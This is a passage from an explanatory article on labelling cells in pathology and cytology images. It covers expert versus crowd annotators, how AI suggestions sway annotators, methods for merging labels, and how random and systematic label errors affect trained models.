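|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 40% |
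| 3 | 97% | 78% | 35% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 87% | 29% |
| 15 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 21% |

Three annotators are nearly enough to label an easy cell, but the label for a harder cell still benefits from a fifteenth annotator. If most people misidentify a cell, each additional annotator makes the wrong label more certain.

Weighting annotators by reliability could help with such cells if the method could identify the few people who recognise them. But a type that makes up 1% of 1,238 nuclei has only about 12 examples, too few to estimate 18 people's error rates. Amgad and colleagues therefore recommend using non-pathologists only for common, visually distinctive cells. They recommend having pathologists label the rest and using additional stains where pathologists disagree.

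The simulation also measured accuracy against the pathologists, so it could not show an error that both groups made.

### Suggestions from an algorithm

Except in the unbiased control, annotators saw suggested outlines and types for many nuclei. The software first outlined dark objects by their colour and shape. It then assigned each object a type based on the region around it, so a nucleus inside a tumour region was labelled a tumour cell. According to the project's page *Data generation*, pathologists had corrected and approved these region labels. A neural network trained on the rough suggestions then produced refined ones. Training on many fields smooths out random mistakes in the rough suggestions, but the network can learn consistent ones.

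Annotators clicked on a nucleus to accept its outline, or drew a box if the outline was wrong or missing. They chose the type themselves, guided by two suggestions, one from the region and one from the network. Their instructions were not to trust the computer too much. The refined suggestions included only 48% of the nuclei in the corrected labels. The table shows how often the suggested type was right for those nuclei.

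| Corrected label | Type suggested by region | Type suggested by network |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour cell | 92% | 69% |
| Stromal cell | 62% | 10% |
| Lymphocyte or plasma cell | 77% | 97% |

The network did so well on lymphocytes partly because it used that label too often. It gave the label to 41% of the nuclei that belonged to other types, including most of the stromal ones. The corrected labels differ from the network's on about 90% of stromal nuclei, so the annotators and coordinators did not simply copy its suggestions. But they had all seen those suggestions, so these percentages may still overstate the algorithm's accuracy.

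According to the NuCLS dataset page *What is different about this data?*, the same people annotated with and without suggestions, so Amgad and colleagues could compare each annotator's two sets of labels. Kappa between the two sets was 0.87 for pathologists and 0.74 for non-pathologists. If the three groups of cells were equally common, pathologists would have changed about 8% of their labels and non-pathologists about 17%.

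Amgad and colleagues concluded that the suggestions did not harm pathologists' decisions and that non-pathologists were easier to influence. The second conclusion is plausible, but self-agreement can't separate the effect of the suggestions from ordinary inconsistency. The B-Path pathologists changed 21% of their diagnoses when they read the same glass slides twice with no algorithm involved. A fair test would need a group that labelled the fields twice without suggestions. The suggestions could also have done some harm despite a high kappa, if the 8% of labels that changed were on the same nuclei for everyone.

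The suggestions appeared to help non-pathologists. The AUROC of their merged labels was 0.95 with refined suggestions and 0.92 without any, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Practice might explain it, because everyone completed the control set before the other two. The non-pathologists had also labelled their single-annotator fields before the control, with suggestions on the screen and pathologists answering questions, and the project regarded that work as their training. They may therefore have performed differently on the control than they would have if they had never seen suggestions.

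The control contains 1,569 nuclei, 16% more than the evaluation set. If the two sets cover the same fields, people may also have searched less carefully when the software had already marked many nuclei for them, an effect that agreement on nucleus type would not show.

### Could the reference reveal a planted error?

The improvement from 0.92 to 0.95 is only as trustworthy as the reference. The project inferred a separate reference for each of its three sets, so the pathologists whose labels produced the evaluation set's reference had apparently seen the same refined suggestions as the non-pathologists. If both groups accept a wrong suggestion, their merged labels match and the non-pathologists appear to be right.

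In a hypothetical example, there are 100 nuclei of two types. The suggested labels are wrong for ten of them, and everyone accepts every suggestion. Without suggestions, the two groups make mistakes independently of each other.

| | No suggestions | Suggestions, all accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Non-pathologists' labels that are correct | 92 | 90 |
| Pathologists' labels that are correct | 96 | 90 |
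| Non-pathologists' labels that match the pathologists' | 89 | 100 |

The non-pathologists get slightly worse, but their measured accuracy rises from 89% to 100%. NuCLS annotators were far more sceptical than this. The gain may well be real, but the comparison can't distinguish higher accuracy from more shared error.

The project's published data allow a better test. The pathologists did not label the single-annotator fields, so they had probably seen few or no suggestions before they completed the control. Scoring the evaluation set's labels against the control's reference, wherever the fields are the same, would show whether the suggestions moved people's labels towards or away from those that pathologists give unaided. Nuclei on which both groups switched to the suggested type would be worth re-examining.

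Even that reference would not be independent of the non-pathologists' training. The senior pathologist who approved the corrected labels also annotated the shared fields, and the other pathologists who annotated them were asked to answer questions on Slack. A student who learned a mistaken rule from these pathologists would score well for following it. Everyone's instructions also began with the region labels. On difficult slides, annotators were told that a nucleus outside a tumour region was more likely to belong to a non-tumour cell. This advice is sensible, but where a region's border is wrong, it makes everyone more likely to make the same mistake.

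The way the project chose its fields could also hide errors. Half the fields came from a pool where the network had low confidence about many nuclei or had outlined objects of extreme size. A kind of nucleus that the network mislabelled with high confidence would have been less likely to reach the annotators.

### Later experiments with suggested answers

Experienced pathologists follow wrong suggestions too. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI model's estimate on the screen. The model was accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on many of the others. The experts' estimates improved overall, but in 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had first been on the correct side of a 25% threshold moved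 to the wrong side, where the model's estimate also was. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of these estimates might have crossed the threshold anyway.

A common measure of such influence is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If an expert first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, the AI's advice has a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a regression and found that the model's estimate had nearly as much weight as the expert's own earlier one, and more under time pressure. More experienced experts relied on it less, which fits the difference between pathologists and non-pathologists in NuCLS.

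The formula also shows that if every annotator gives the AI's suggestion a weight of 0.5, the differences between their estimates halve, whatever the suggestion is. For example, annotators' own estimates for an image with 40% tumour cells might average 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. An AI suggestion of 40% would leave the average unchanged and reduce the standard deviation to 5 points. A suggestion of 60% would also reduce the standard deviation to 5 points, but would raise the average to 50%. Better agreement after suggestions are introduced is therefore no evidence that the suggestions were right.

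The effort needed to reject a suggestion also matters. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Some only had to flag errors, while others also had to supply the right value. The second group corrected fewer errors and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Beck and colleagues also warn that when annotators have seen the same suggestions, their agreement may make the labels look better than they are.

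The task had little to do with pathology, but NuCLS had a similar imbalance, because accepting an outline took one click and rejecting it meant drawing a box. The imbalance should affect types less than outlines, since an annotator could accept the outline and still choose another type. Amgad and colleagues compared some accepted outlines with a senior pathologist's tracings and found good overlap, with a pixel-level F1 of 0.85. They acknowledge that the software worked best on simple, separate nuclei, so the dataset probably has too few outlines of crowded or pale ones.

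### A crowd checked against protein markers

Asif, Rajpoot and colleagues reviewed the field in *Unleashing the potential of AI for pathology* (2023), a year after NuCLS appeared. They accepted that the medical students in NuCLS had labelled nuclei with considerable accuracy, but thought crowdsourcing was unproven for harder tasks. A Dutch team has since tested people with no medical background against a reference that does not depend on H&E alone.

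In *Crowdsourcing enables robust cell annotation for breast cancer pathology*, Klöckner, Cesur and colleagues (2026) scanned H&E-stained breast cancer tissue, removed the stain and stained the same section for 32 markers, most of them proteins that distinguish cell types. Two pathologists labelled about 8,000 cells with both images side by side. In a mobile game called Tilly, 280 players sorted the same cells into tumour cells, lymphocytes and fibroblasts using only the H&E image. The game showed no suggested answers. The table compares each group's majority vote with the marker-based labels.

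| | Non-experts | Semi-experts | Pathologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 227 | 42 | 11 |
| Labels per cell (median) | 16 | 6 | 5 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Average share of votes for the winning label | 79% | 84% | 89% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 82% | 83% | 83% |
| F1 for fibroblasts | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Pathologists agreed with each other much more than non-experts did, but their majority vote was only about one percentage point more accurate. The comparison is imperfect, because the pathologists labelled only 1,700 of the cells and the non-experts had three times as many votes on each. Even so, a project that chose its annotators by alpha would have strongly preferred the pathologists, despite the small gain in accuracy.

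The pathologists' votes also suggest that they made some of the same errors. If each of five pathologists were right 89% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right on about 99% of cells, but it was right on 83%. Weighting the votes with the Dawid–Skene method did not help, since it barely changed the labels.

All three groups had most trouble with fibroblasts, which they often mistook for tumour cells. One such cell was probably an activated fibroblast, which develops near tumours and can have an abnormal-looking nucleus. The tutorial described fibroblasts as spindle-shaped and tumour cells as large and irregular, which may have encouraged the error among beginners, but pathologists, who did not need the tutorial, made it too. Collecting sixteen votes per cell did not correct it. These errors have little effect on overall accuracy because fibroblasts make up only 11%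 of the cells of these three types.

The marker-based labels also have weaknesses. The two pathologists labelled different cells and only spot-checked each other's work, so there is no figure for their agreement. They identified fibroblasts by shape as well as markers, so the reference is not fully independent of H&E. But it revealed an error that every group made, and a reference made by more pathologists looking at H&E would probably have repeated that error.

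About 1,200 of the objects were macrophages, plasma cells or other types the game had no category for, or were not cells at all. Players chose "I don't recognize this cell" 914 times, always for one of these objects. But if the game showed these objects as often as the rest, players chose that option for only about 4% of the labels they gave them, and chose one of the three named types for the other 96%.

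## Four cytology experts and 34 cell classes on one platform

In *CytoCrowd* (Si, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), four pathologists had to find the cells, draw a box around each one and choose its type from 34 classes. This task left more room for disagreement than Tilly, whose players sorted cells that somebody else had already found.

The images come from cytology, the study of loose cells. A doctor brushes or scrapes cells from a surface, as in a Pap smear of the cervix, or draws them out through a needle. A laboratory then spreads them on glass. According to *A Cytology Dataset for Early Detection of Oral Squamous Cell Carcinoma* (2025), brushing cells from the mouth is cheaper and less invasive than cutting out tissue, but variability between observers remains a problem.

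A cytology slide shows no tissue architecture, and the cells may lie singly, in clumps or on top of each other. Annotators can disagree about whether an object exists, because one sees a cell where another sees debris, or one boxes a whole clump while another boxes each cell in it. They can also disagree about where an object's edge is, particularly when cells overlap. Even if they agree on both, they can give the cell different names.

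The four pathologists came from one company, LBP Medicine Science & Technology in Guangzhou. Each was board-certified and had more than ten years' experience. They worked separately on a platform built by a partner university and drew 14,579 boxes on 446 images.

### Existence, edges and class

Only 11% of the cells had marks from all four pathologists, and 35% had a mark from just one. If these are shares of all cells marked by at least one pathologist, the pooled F1 score for pairs of pathologists was between 0.43 and 0.63, depending on how many of the remaining cells had two marks and how many had three. Breast pathologists searching for mitotic figures had reached 0.57 to 0.67.

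The instructions may explain some of this disagreement. The pathologists were looking for "objects of interest", so a missing box could mean that someone saw the cell and thought it unimportant. For *RIVA*, Perez Bianchi, Anselmo and colleagues (2025) instead asked four cytopathologists in Buenos Aires to mark every recognisable cell in 400 Pap smear images. Of the cells that at least two people marked, all four marked about 46% in RIVA and 17% in CytoCrowd. RIVA's annotators also only clicked on the nucleus, and clicks are easier to match than boxes.

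For agreement on where box edges lie, Si and colleagues report an average Jaccard index of 0.664 between pairs of boxes. Two square boxes of equal size overlap this much when one is shifted sideways by a fifth of its width, and two boxes with the same centre overlap this much when one is 23% wider and taller. The average depends on the overlap threshold for matching boxes, which Si and colleagues don't state.

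They give no figure for agreement on class. RIVA gives a rough idea of what to expect, although it has eight classes instead of 34. The table covers the 2,156 cells that all four RIVA annotators marked. The right-hand column merges the eight classes into "lesion" and "no lesion".

| | Eight classes | Two classes |
|---|---|---|
| All four chose the same class | 30% | 75% |
| Three of the four chose the same class | 38% | 17% |
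| Average agreement between two annotators | 49–60% | 86% |
| Estimated reliability of one annotator | 74% | 94% |

The last row gives estimates of how often an annotator chooses a cell's most likely class, though the abstract of the RIVA paper presents them as agreement rates. If four people each choose that class independently with probability p, all four choose it with probability p⁴, which is 0.30 for p = 0.74. This calculation assumes that the four are equally skilled. The most likely class may not be the correct one.

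Most disagreements in RIVA were between related classes, such as inflamed cells and cells with slight changes of uncertain significance. Cytologists disagree in routine work too. Giachini and Sani (2025) found moderate agreement on 5,673 abnormal or difficult Pap slides, each read by about eight cytologists.

### A reference made from the annotators' own boxes

A senior pathologist with more than 15 years' experience reviewed all 14,579 boxes, then merged and corrected them to produce a reference of 6,402 objects. Si and colleagues describe the reference as a separate standard that allows objective evaluation. The pathologist apparently wasn't one of the four annotators but did see their boxes and labels, so the reference isn't independent of their work. Si and colleagues don't mention whether the pathologist also worked for LBP.

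When a reviewer creates the reference by checking existing labels, those labels can look more accurate than they are. Suppose the majority label is wrong on 15 of 100 cells, and the reviewer corrects five errors but accepts the other ten. The majority vote then matches the reference on 95 cells, although only 85 of its labels are correct. The reference is also likely to miss any cell that all four annotators overlooked, unless the reviewer searched the images as well as checking the boxes.

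The individual annotations and the reference are both public, so other researchers could count how often the senior pathologist overruled a label on which all four annotators agreed. A low count would be ambiguous, because the senior pathologist may have accepted errors that all four shared. A better test would be to have a pathologist from another laboratory label a sample of the unanimously labeled cells without seeing the existing labels.

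Si and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one expert may introduce bias and suggest adding labels verified by biopsy. A biopsy could confirm that a patient has a lesion, but it couldn't determine the class of every loose cell on the slide.

### Majority voting against five other methods

The researchers tested six ways of combining the four pathologists' labels.

| Method | How it treats the annotators | Accuracy |
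|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Gives everyone an equal vote | 0.903 |
| LFC | Estimates a table of error rates for each person, starting from prior assumptions | 0.896 |
| Dawid–Skene | Estimates a table of error rates for each person | 0.893 |
| ZenCrowd | Estimates one reliability for each person | 0.883 |
| CATD | Weights votes by reliability, allowing for how many labels each person gave | 0.857 |
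| PM | Weights votes by closeness to the current consensus | 0.855 |

None of the elaborate methods beat majority voting. Si and colleagues suggest that these methods have no advantage when every annotator is a reliable expert. However, majority voting leads LFC by only 0.7 percentage points, and they give no confidence intervals.

The accuracy figures also leave out disagreement over whether a cell exists. A combined box counts only if its Jaccard index with a reference box is above 0.5, and accuracy is the share of those boxes with the right class. A method that finds 60 of 100 reference objects and classifies 54 of them correctly has an accuracy of 90%, even if it also boxes 50 pieces of debris. The paper doesn't report how many of each method's boxes counted.

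The same problem affects the benchmark's comparison of AI models. DeepEdit, a model for outlining objects in medical images, scored 0.899, almost the same as the majority vote. The model and the pathologists may have found different cells, so the similar scores don't show that DeepEdit reads a slide as well as four pathologists together.

The elaborate methods also had little data to work with. About a third of the cells had only one label, so there was nothing to combine. With 34 classes, the Dawid–Skene method has to estimate 34 × 33 = 1,122 error rates for each pathologist. Each pathologist supplied about 3,600 labels on average, or roughly three per error rate, and rare classes would have far fewer.

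### When a simple vote is hard to beat

Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, showed when majority vote is the best possible rule for combining annotators' labels. In the simplest case, there are two classes and an odd number of annotators, who err independently and at the same rate, below 50%. Majority vote is then the best possible rule if the rarer class's share of the items is larger than the error rate.

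For example, if three annotators each err 10% of the time and two of them call a cell abnormal, the third's vote cancels one of theirs. The remaining vote multiplies the odds that the cell is abnormal by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. If 20% of cells are abnormal, the odds rise from 1:4 to 9:4, so the majority is probably right. If only 5% are abnormal, the odds rise from 1:19 to 9:19, so the cell is still probably normal.

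With more classes, the limit concerns how much more common one class can be than another:

largest ratio = (1 − error rate) × (number of classes − 1) / error rate

For 34 classes and a 10% error rate, the ratio is 297, which suggests that a majority vote would be safe for almost any mix of cells. But the formula assumes that wrong labels are spread evenly over the other 33 classes. If annotators confuse a class with only one other, the two-class rule applies and the ratio falls to 9. Majority voting would then be unreliable for a cell type 20 times rarer than its look-alike. Si and colleagues don't publish the number of cells in each class, so it's unclear how often this happens in CytoCrowd.

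Other benchmarks have produced mixed results. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, compared label-combining methods on six collections of text, images and music with known answers. They concentrated on item response models, which come from the theory of school tests. The simplest version gives every annotator an ability and every item a difficulty:

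P(correct label) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

In an item response model, an annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with a difficulty of 0, and 50% of the time on one with a difficulty of 2. These models had the highest F1 on four of the six datasets, but by small margins. Methods that estimate which classes people confuse did particularly well on photographs of 15 look-alike animal species. Each annotator had supplied about 2,600 labels for these photographs, or 12 for every error rate the Dawid–Skene method must estimate.

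Modelling difficulty doesn't reveal shared errors either, because an item on which everyone makes the same mistake looks easy.

### Four annotators from one company

CytoCrowd shows that elaborate methods gained nothing for these four pathologists when measured against this reference on the cells that counted towards accuracy. It can't show what would happen with annotators of mixed skill, for whom weighting should matter more. Four people are also too few to represent cytologists in general, however many cells they label. Like the Vancouver pathologists who graded prostate cancer, they may share a local habit.

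Elaborate methods of combining labels can do worse than a majority vote when annotators share errors, as an experiment with AI models shows. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) collected 13 AI agents' answers to 160 multiple-choice questions. Six of the agents were variants of one weak model, and each was right less than half the time. A majority vote of all 13 was right on 62% of questions, but the Dawid–Skene method was right on only 50%. It rated the six as the most reliable because they agreed with each other, and its answers matched their most common answer on 98.8% of questions.

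Counting agents that share a model as roughly one vote raised accuracy to 72%. But the same correction usually lowered accuracy in smaller pools where the largest group was the most accurate. Berti-Equille tested two statistics that don't require known answers, and neither reliably distinguished the two situations. The two groups of pathologists on the cervical slides posed the same problem.

On three of the four benchmarks, picking the agent that scored best on 20 questions with known answers worked better than any way of combining the agents. Pathologists would need a larger test, because they probably differ less than the agents, whose accuracy on the 160 questions ranged from 43% to 83%. Telling an expert who is right 88% of the time from one who is right 92% would take about 450 cells, if a gap of two standard errors is enough.

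### Asking another expert only when needed

All four pathologists annotated the images in CytoCrowd, although many cells may not need four opinions. In *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts*, Bary, Godelaine and colleagues (2025) propose a way to decide case by case how many experts to ask, without knowing in advance how good any of them are.

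1. Give each expert a trust score, (s + 1) / (t + 2), where t is the number of cases they have labelled and s is the estimated number they got right. A newcomer starts at 0.5.
2. Rank the experts and ask the top two. The ranking can favour the most trusted experts, give extra chances to those with few cases, or be random.
3. For each possible class, multiply together one number per expert. This is the trust score if the expert chose that class, and otherwise (1 − trust) / (number of classes − 1).
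4. Divide each product by the sum of all the products. The largest result is the confidence in the leading class.
5. Stop if the confidence reaches a chosen threshold. Otherwise ask the next expert and repeat steps 3 and 4.
6. After each case, re-estimate how often every expert has been right, using the same kind of alternation as the Dawid–Skene method.

With five classes and experts who each have a trust score of 0.8, two matching answers give 98% confidence. If the threshold is 90%, no third expert is needed. Two conflicting answers give only 46% each, and a third that matches one of them raises confidence in that answer to 93%.

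The adaptive method reduced the number of labels most on a set of tweets about the weather, where it needed an average of six per tweet to reach 88% accuracy. Asking a fixed number of people required 12. The adaptive method collected labels from many people at first, then from fewer as its estimates of their reliability improved.

No clinicians took part in any of the three tests. Online workers had labelled the tweets and a set of music clips, and six neural networks served as the "experts" for the images of brain tumours. Bary and colleagues explain that they lacked a large dataset with both clinicians' labels and known answers.

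The method assumes that experts make errors independently, but the neural networks evidently did not. On average, each network was right on 69% of the images, and their majority vote was right on 75%. The vote would have been right on about 95% if the networks had all been equally accurate, with independent errors spread evenly over the other four classes. When experts tend to make the same errors, the calculated confidence is too high, and the method may stop after two of them have made the same mistake.

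The method also assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the classes, which would cause further trouble in cytology. With 34 equally common classes and two experts with trust scores of 0.8, it calculates that matching answers are wrong about once in 500 cases. If every error went to the same look-alike class, matching answers would be wrong once in 17 cases, even if the two experts erred independently. A project using this method could send a random sample of the early-stopped cases to experts from another laboratory and compare the observed error rate with the calculated one.

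The method also assumes that there is already an item to classify. In CytoCrowd, someone would first have to find the cell, and if only two of the four pathologists searched an image, they would miss some cells that the other two would have marked.

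## What random and systematic label errors do to a trained model

Some labels will be wrong however a project merges its annotators' answers. How much these errors harm a model trained on the labels depends on how many there are and whether they follow a pattern. Random errors are unrelated to what an image shows and go equally often in either direction. Systematic errors go mostly one way or affect one kind of image, so a model can learn them.

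### Why a model averages out some errors and copies others

Training adjusts a model to reduce the average penalty for mismatches between its predictions and the labels. If similar images have conflicting labels, the penalty is lowest when the model predicts something in between, which is the mean if the labels are percentages and the penalty is the squared error. If pathologists' estimates for regions with 40% tumour scatter evenly around 40%, the model learns to predict 40%, but if everyone estimates ten points too high, it learns to predict 50%.

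When labels are categories, the model learns how often similar images received each label. Suppose a model classifies cells as normal or abnormal using only a score for how irregular the nucleus is. It calls a cell abnormal if more than half of the training cells with the same score were labeled abnormal.

| Irregularity score | Cells that are abnormal | Labelled abnormal if annotators get 20% of all cells wrong | Labelled abnormal if annotators miss 20% of abnormal cells |
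|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 26% | 8% |
| 40 | 30% | 38% | 24% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 60 | 70% | 62% | 56% |
| 70 | 90% | 74% | 72% |
| Model's threshold | 50 | 50 | 56 |

Errors in both directions bring the percentages closer to 50% but don't move the threshold. One-sided errors move the threshold to 56, so the model classifies cells with scores between 50 and 56 as normal, although most of them are abnormal. More labels of the same kind would only bring the model's threshold closer to 56.

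Voting helps if the annotators miss different cells. If five annotators each miss 20% of the abnormal cells independently, their majority vote misses 6%, and the threshold falls back to about 51.5. If all five miss the same cells, the threshold stays at 56. If those cells also look alike, for instance because their nuclei are pale, a model that sees the whole image can learn to call pale abnormal nuclei normal.

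Even random errors can harm a model, because deep networks may fit the wrong labels and then perform worse on new images (*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, 2025). This is more likely when there are few images to average over.

Label errors in real datasets are often systematic. According to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, label errors in cancer datasets are more often skewed towards some categories than spread evenly. *Decoupled Single-Mask Annotation Noise Detection via Cross-Sectional Patch Self-Consistency* (2026) found that errors in outlines of blood vessels depended on the vessel's direction, size and brightness.

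### Experiments with deliberate errors

Researchers measure the harm by adding errors to the training labels and testing the model on unaltered labels. D'Amato, van der Laak and Ciompi (2025) did this in *Weakly supervised regression enables interpretable tumor detection in whole-slide histopathology*, using models that estimate the percentage of tissue on an H&E slide that is tumour. They shifted each training label by a random amount, drawn evenly from a range of ±10, ±30 or ±50 percentage points. At ±30, a slide with 40% tumour could get any label from 10% to 70%.

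The table shows how well the simplest model's estimates correlated with the unaltered percentages. This model averages its predictions over small patches of the slide.

| Tissue | Slides | Correlation, no added error | Correlation, ±50 points | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, surgical | 595 | Above 0.95 | Above 0.83 | 14% |
| Colon, surgical | 571 | 0.96 | About 0.52 | 46% |
| Lymph nodes | 399 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 37% |
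| Colon biopsies | 6,556 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 10% |
| Skin | 5,147 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 6% |

Performance fell least on the two largest datasets, as expected if the model averages over many slides. But size can't fully explain the differences, because the two surgical datasets are about the same size and performance fell three times as much on one as on the other.

The added errors were symmetric, so the experiment tested the kind of error that a model can average out. In the preprint *No negatives needed* (2025), D'Amato and colleagues acknowledge that evenly distributed errors may not match the variability of clinical annotations. The correlation, like the ICC for consistency, would not have detected a constant bias, such as training labels that were all ten points too high.

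Models that classify slides also tolerate some wrong labels. In *Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels*, they tolerated about 10% mislabelled slides in tasks with two categories and about 20% in tasks with more.

Most direct comparisons of random and systematic errors use medical images other than pathology slides. Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, altered the outlines of brain tumours on MRI scans and measured how much the pixel-level F1 score fell when a model was trained on the altered outlines instead of the originals.

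| Error in the training outlines | Type | Fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Large random distortions | Random | 4–6% |
| Shift of 5 pixels, always the same way | Systematic | About 10% |
| Shift of 30 pixels, always the same way | Systematic | 27–53% |
| Random rectangle removed, half the tumour on average | Mostly random | None |
| Left half of every tumour removed | Systematic | 5–8% |

The experiment probably understates the harm from random errors. The software introduced a new error into the outline each time the model trained on an image, as if a different annotator had outlined the tumour every time. A real dataset usually has one outline per image, and any mistake in it stays the same throughout training.

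Leaving the left halves of tumours out of the labels did surprisingly little harm. A model that had learned to mark exactly the right half of every tumour would have an F1 of only 0.67. A model can copy a systematic error only to the extent that the image shows where the error occurs. The loss was probably small because the two halves of a tumour look much the same, so the model could not easily tell which pixels to leave out.

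When some annotators draw outlines too small and others draw them too large, their errors can partly cancel out. In *Quantitative Impact of Label Noise on the Quality of Segmentation* (2019), performance fell quickly when the altered brain tumour outlines were all too small or all too large, and more slowly when the two were mixed at random.

Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training*, repeated the comparison on 500 heart ultrasound images. They added errors to the labels by leaving part of a structure unlabelled, moving its boundary, or giving one structure another's label. Random errors could affect any structure, while systematic errors always affected the same structure or went in the same direction. Random errors had little effect on the model. Systematic ones did more harm, particularly moved boundaries and swapped labels,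 although the model stayed fairly accurate with such errors in up to half of the images. A habit that all annotators share could affect every image, leaving no correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones.

Islam and colleagues also tried to repair the labels automatically. Their software flagged images whose effect on the model fluctuated unusually during training and replaced those images' labels with the model's own predictions. The table shows how closely the labels overlapped with the originals, measured by pixel-level F1, when part of a structure was missing.

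| | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| After repair, 12.5% of images affected | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| After repair, 25% affected | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| After repair, 50% affected | 0.90 | 0.69 |

When half of the images had systematic label errors, replacing the labels with the model's predictions achieved almost nothing. The model had probably learned the errors, so its predictions were no better than the labels they replaced.

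### Two groups of lung pathologists

Two models can agree closely because their training labels were nearly the same. *Human and AI Collaboration to Embrace Diagnostic Diversity and Redefine Ground Truth*, a talk at the Digital Pathology Association's 2025 conference, described two models that classify lung adenocarcinoma, a common lung cancer, by its growth pattern. The researchers sorted 18 pathologists by how similarly they labelled, which gave a group of ten and a group of five, with three people excluded. One model was trained on each group's consensus labels. Kappa between the models was 0.93, and both had similarly strong correlations with patients' survival.

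For *Overcoming the Interobserver Variability in Lung Adenocarcinoma Subtyping* (Lami, Bychkov and colleagues, 2022), seventeen experts and one trainee labelled 4,702 small patches from 12 tumours. A patch had a consensus label in the larger group if at least six of its ten pathologists agreed, and in the smaller group if at least three of its five did. Both groups reached a consensus on 3,529 patches, and their labels matched on 3,312 of these, or 94%. Excluding the patches that both groups labelled free of cancer, the published counts imply that at least 84% matched.

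The two groups of pathologists gave similar labels. Fleiss's kappa was 0.59 within the larger group and 0.56 within the smaller, compared with 0.59 for all 18 pathologists. The two groups differed mainly on one tumour, which the larger group called invasive mucinous and the smaller called micropapillary or another type. With such similar labels, a high kappa between the two models is unsurprising and is weak evidence that either model is right.

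The link with survival is better evidence because survival is recorded independently of the labels. But it may not show which group was right about the disputed tumour. Lami and colleagues note that pathologists consider both patterns high-grade, so a prediction based on grade could be the same under either label. They also note that invasive mucinous tumours have a different genetic signature, so a molecular test might show which label is correct.

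Five other pathologists then diagnosed 99 cases before and after seeing the models' output. Kappa between the only two junior readers rose from 0.59 to 0.81, and a beginner's kappa with the AI rose from 0.55 to 0.92.

This rise doesn't show that the junior readers became more accurate, because shared advice can raise agreement even when the advice is wrong. The survival results make it plausible that the advice was often good. The researchers could test whether it helped by comparing the old and new diagnoses, in cases where a reader changed the diagnosis, with a molecular test or the patient's outcome.

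The talk's organisers argued that showing two models' answers encouraged readers to reflect instead of passively accepting the output. But with a kappa of 0.93, the models probably differed on only about one case in 15 or 20, so readers rarely had two different answers to choose between.

### Soft labels

A project can use soft labels, which record the share of annotators' votes for each category, rather than merge the votes into a single category. For the B-Path slide that 33% of participants called benign, 48% atypia and 19% DCIS, the model would train on those three percentages instead of the single label "atypia".

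The usual penalty for a soft label is the cross-entropy:

penalty = −(sum over categories of share of votes × log of the model's probability)

When the label is the pathologists' vote shares, the penalty is lowest if the model's probabilities equal those shares. For this slide, a model that predicts the exact shares has a penalty of 1.03, while one that gives atypia 96% and each alternative 2% has a penalty of 2.05. With the single label "atypia", the first model's penalty is 0.73 and the second's is 0.04, so training pushes the model towards high confidence on a slide that pathologists disagreed about.

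Disagreement between annotators can be informative. Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh (2025), in *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?*, compared 5,111 outlines of skin lesions by 15 annotators and found less agreement on malignant lesions than on benign ones. When they trained models to predict the level of agreement as well as the diagnosis, balanced accuracy, the average accuracy over the categories, rose by 4.2%. Merging the outlines would have discarded this information. But agreement also tended to be higher between annotators who used the same tool, so it reflected how people worked as well as what the lesion looked like.

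Soft labels can't correct an error that every annotator makes. If all five annotators mistake a benign cell for tumour, the soft label is 100% tumour, the same as the majority vote. If one of them correctly labels it benign, the soft label is 80% tumour and 20% benign, while the majority vote is still tumour.

### Models that learn each annotator's habits

Another approach is to train a model on everyone's separate labels and let it learn how each person errs. It combines an image classifier with the tables of error rates from the Dawid–Skene method:

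P(annotator's label) = sum over true classes of [P(class, given the image) × P(annotator's label, given the class)]

The classifier supplies the first probability, and the annotator's table supplies the second. Training adjusts both until together they predict the labels each annotator gave. The developer then keeps only the classifier.

Suppose a classifier gives an image a 90% probability of showing tumour, and a strict annotator applies the label "tumour" to 60% of tumour images and 1% of benign images. The probability that this annotator will label the image "tumour" is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 54%. A "benign" label has a probability of about 46%, so training on it changes the classifier little.

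*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that three annotators can be enough to recover the error rates in the Dawid–Skene model, provided that they label enough of the same items and their labels distinguish the classes. For estimating these rates while training a classifier, *Deep Learning From Crowdsourced Labels* (2023) adds the condition that every class has annotators who can reliably tell it from the others.

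This approach fails when annotators share an error, as does the Dawid–Skene method. If every annotator labels a certain kind of benign cell as tumour, the error can end up in the classifier, which the developer keeps, instead of in the annotators' tables.

*Learning from Crowds by Modeling Common Confusions* (2020) comes closest to tackling this problem. Its model has a table of confusions for each annotator and one shared by all of them, and it estimates how likely each label is to come from the shared table. This can help if some annotators avoid the shared mistake some of the time. If they all make it every time, nothing in their labels distinguishes it from the truth.

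### RaLMPH

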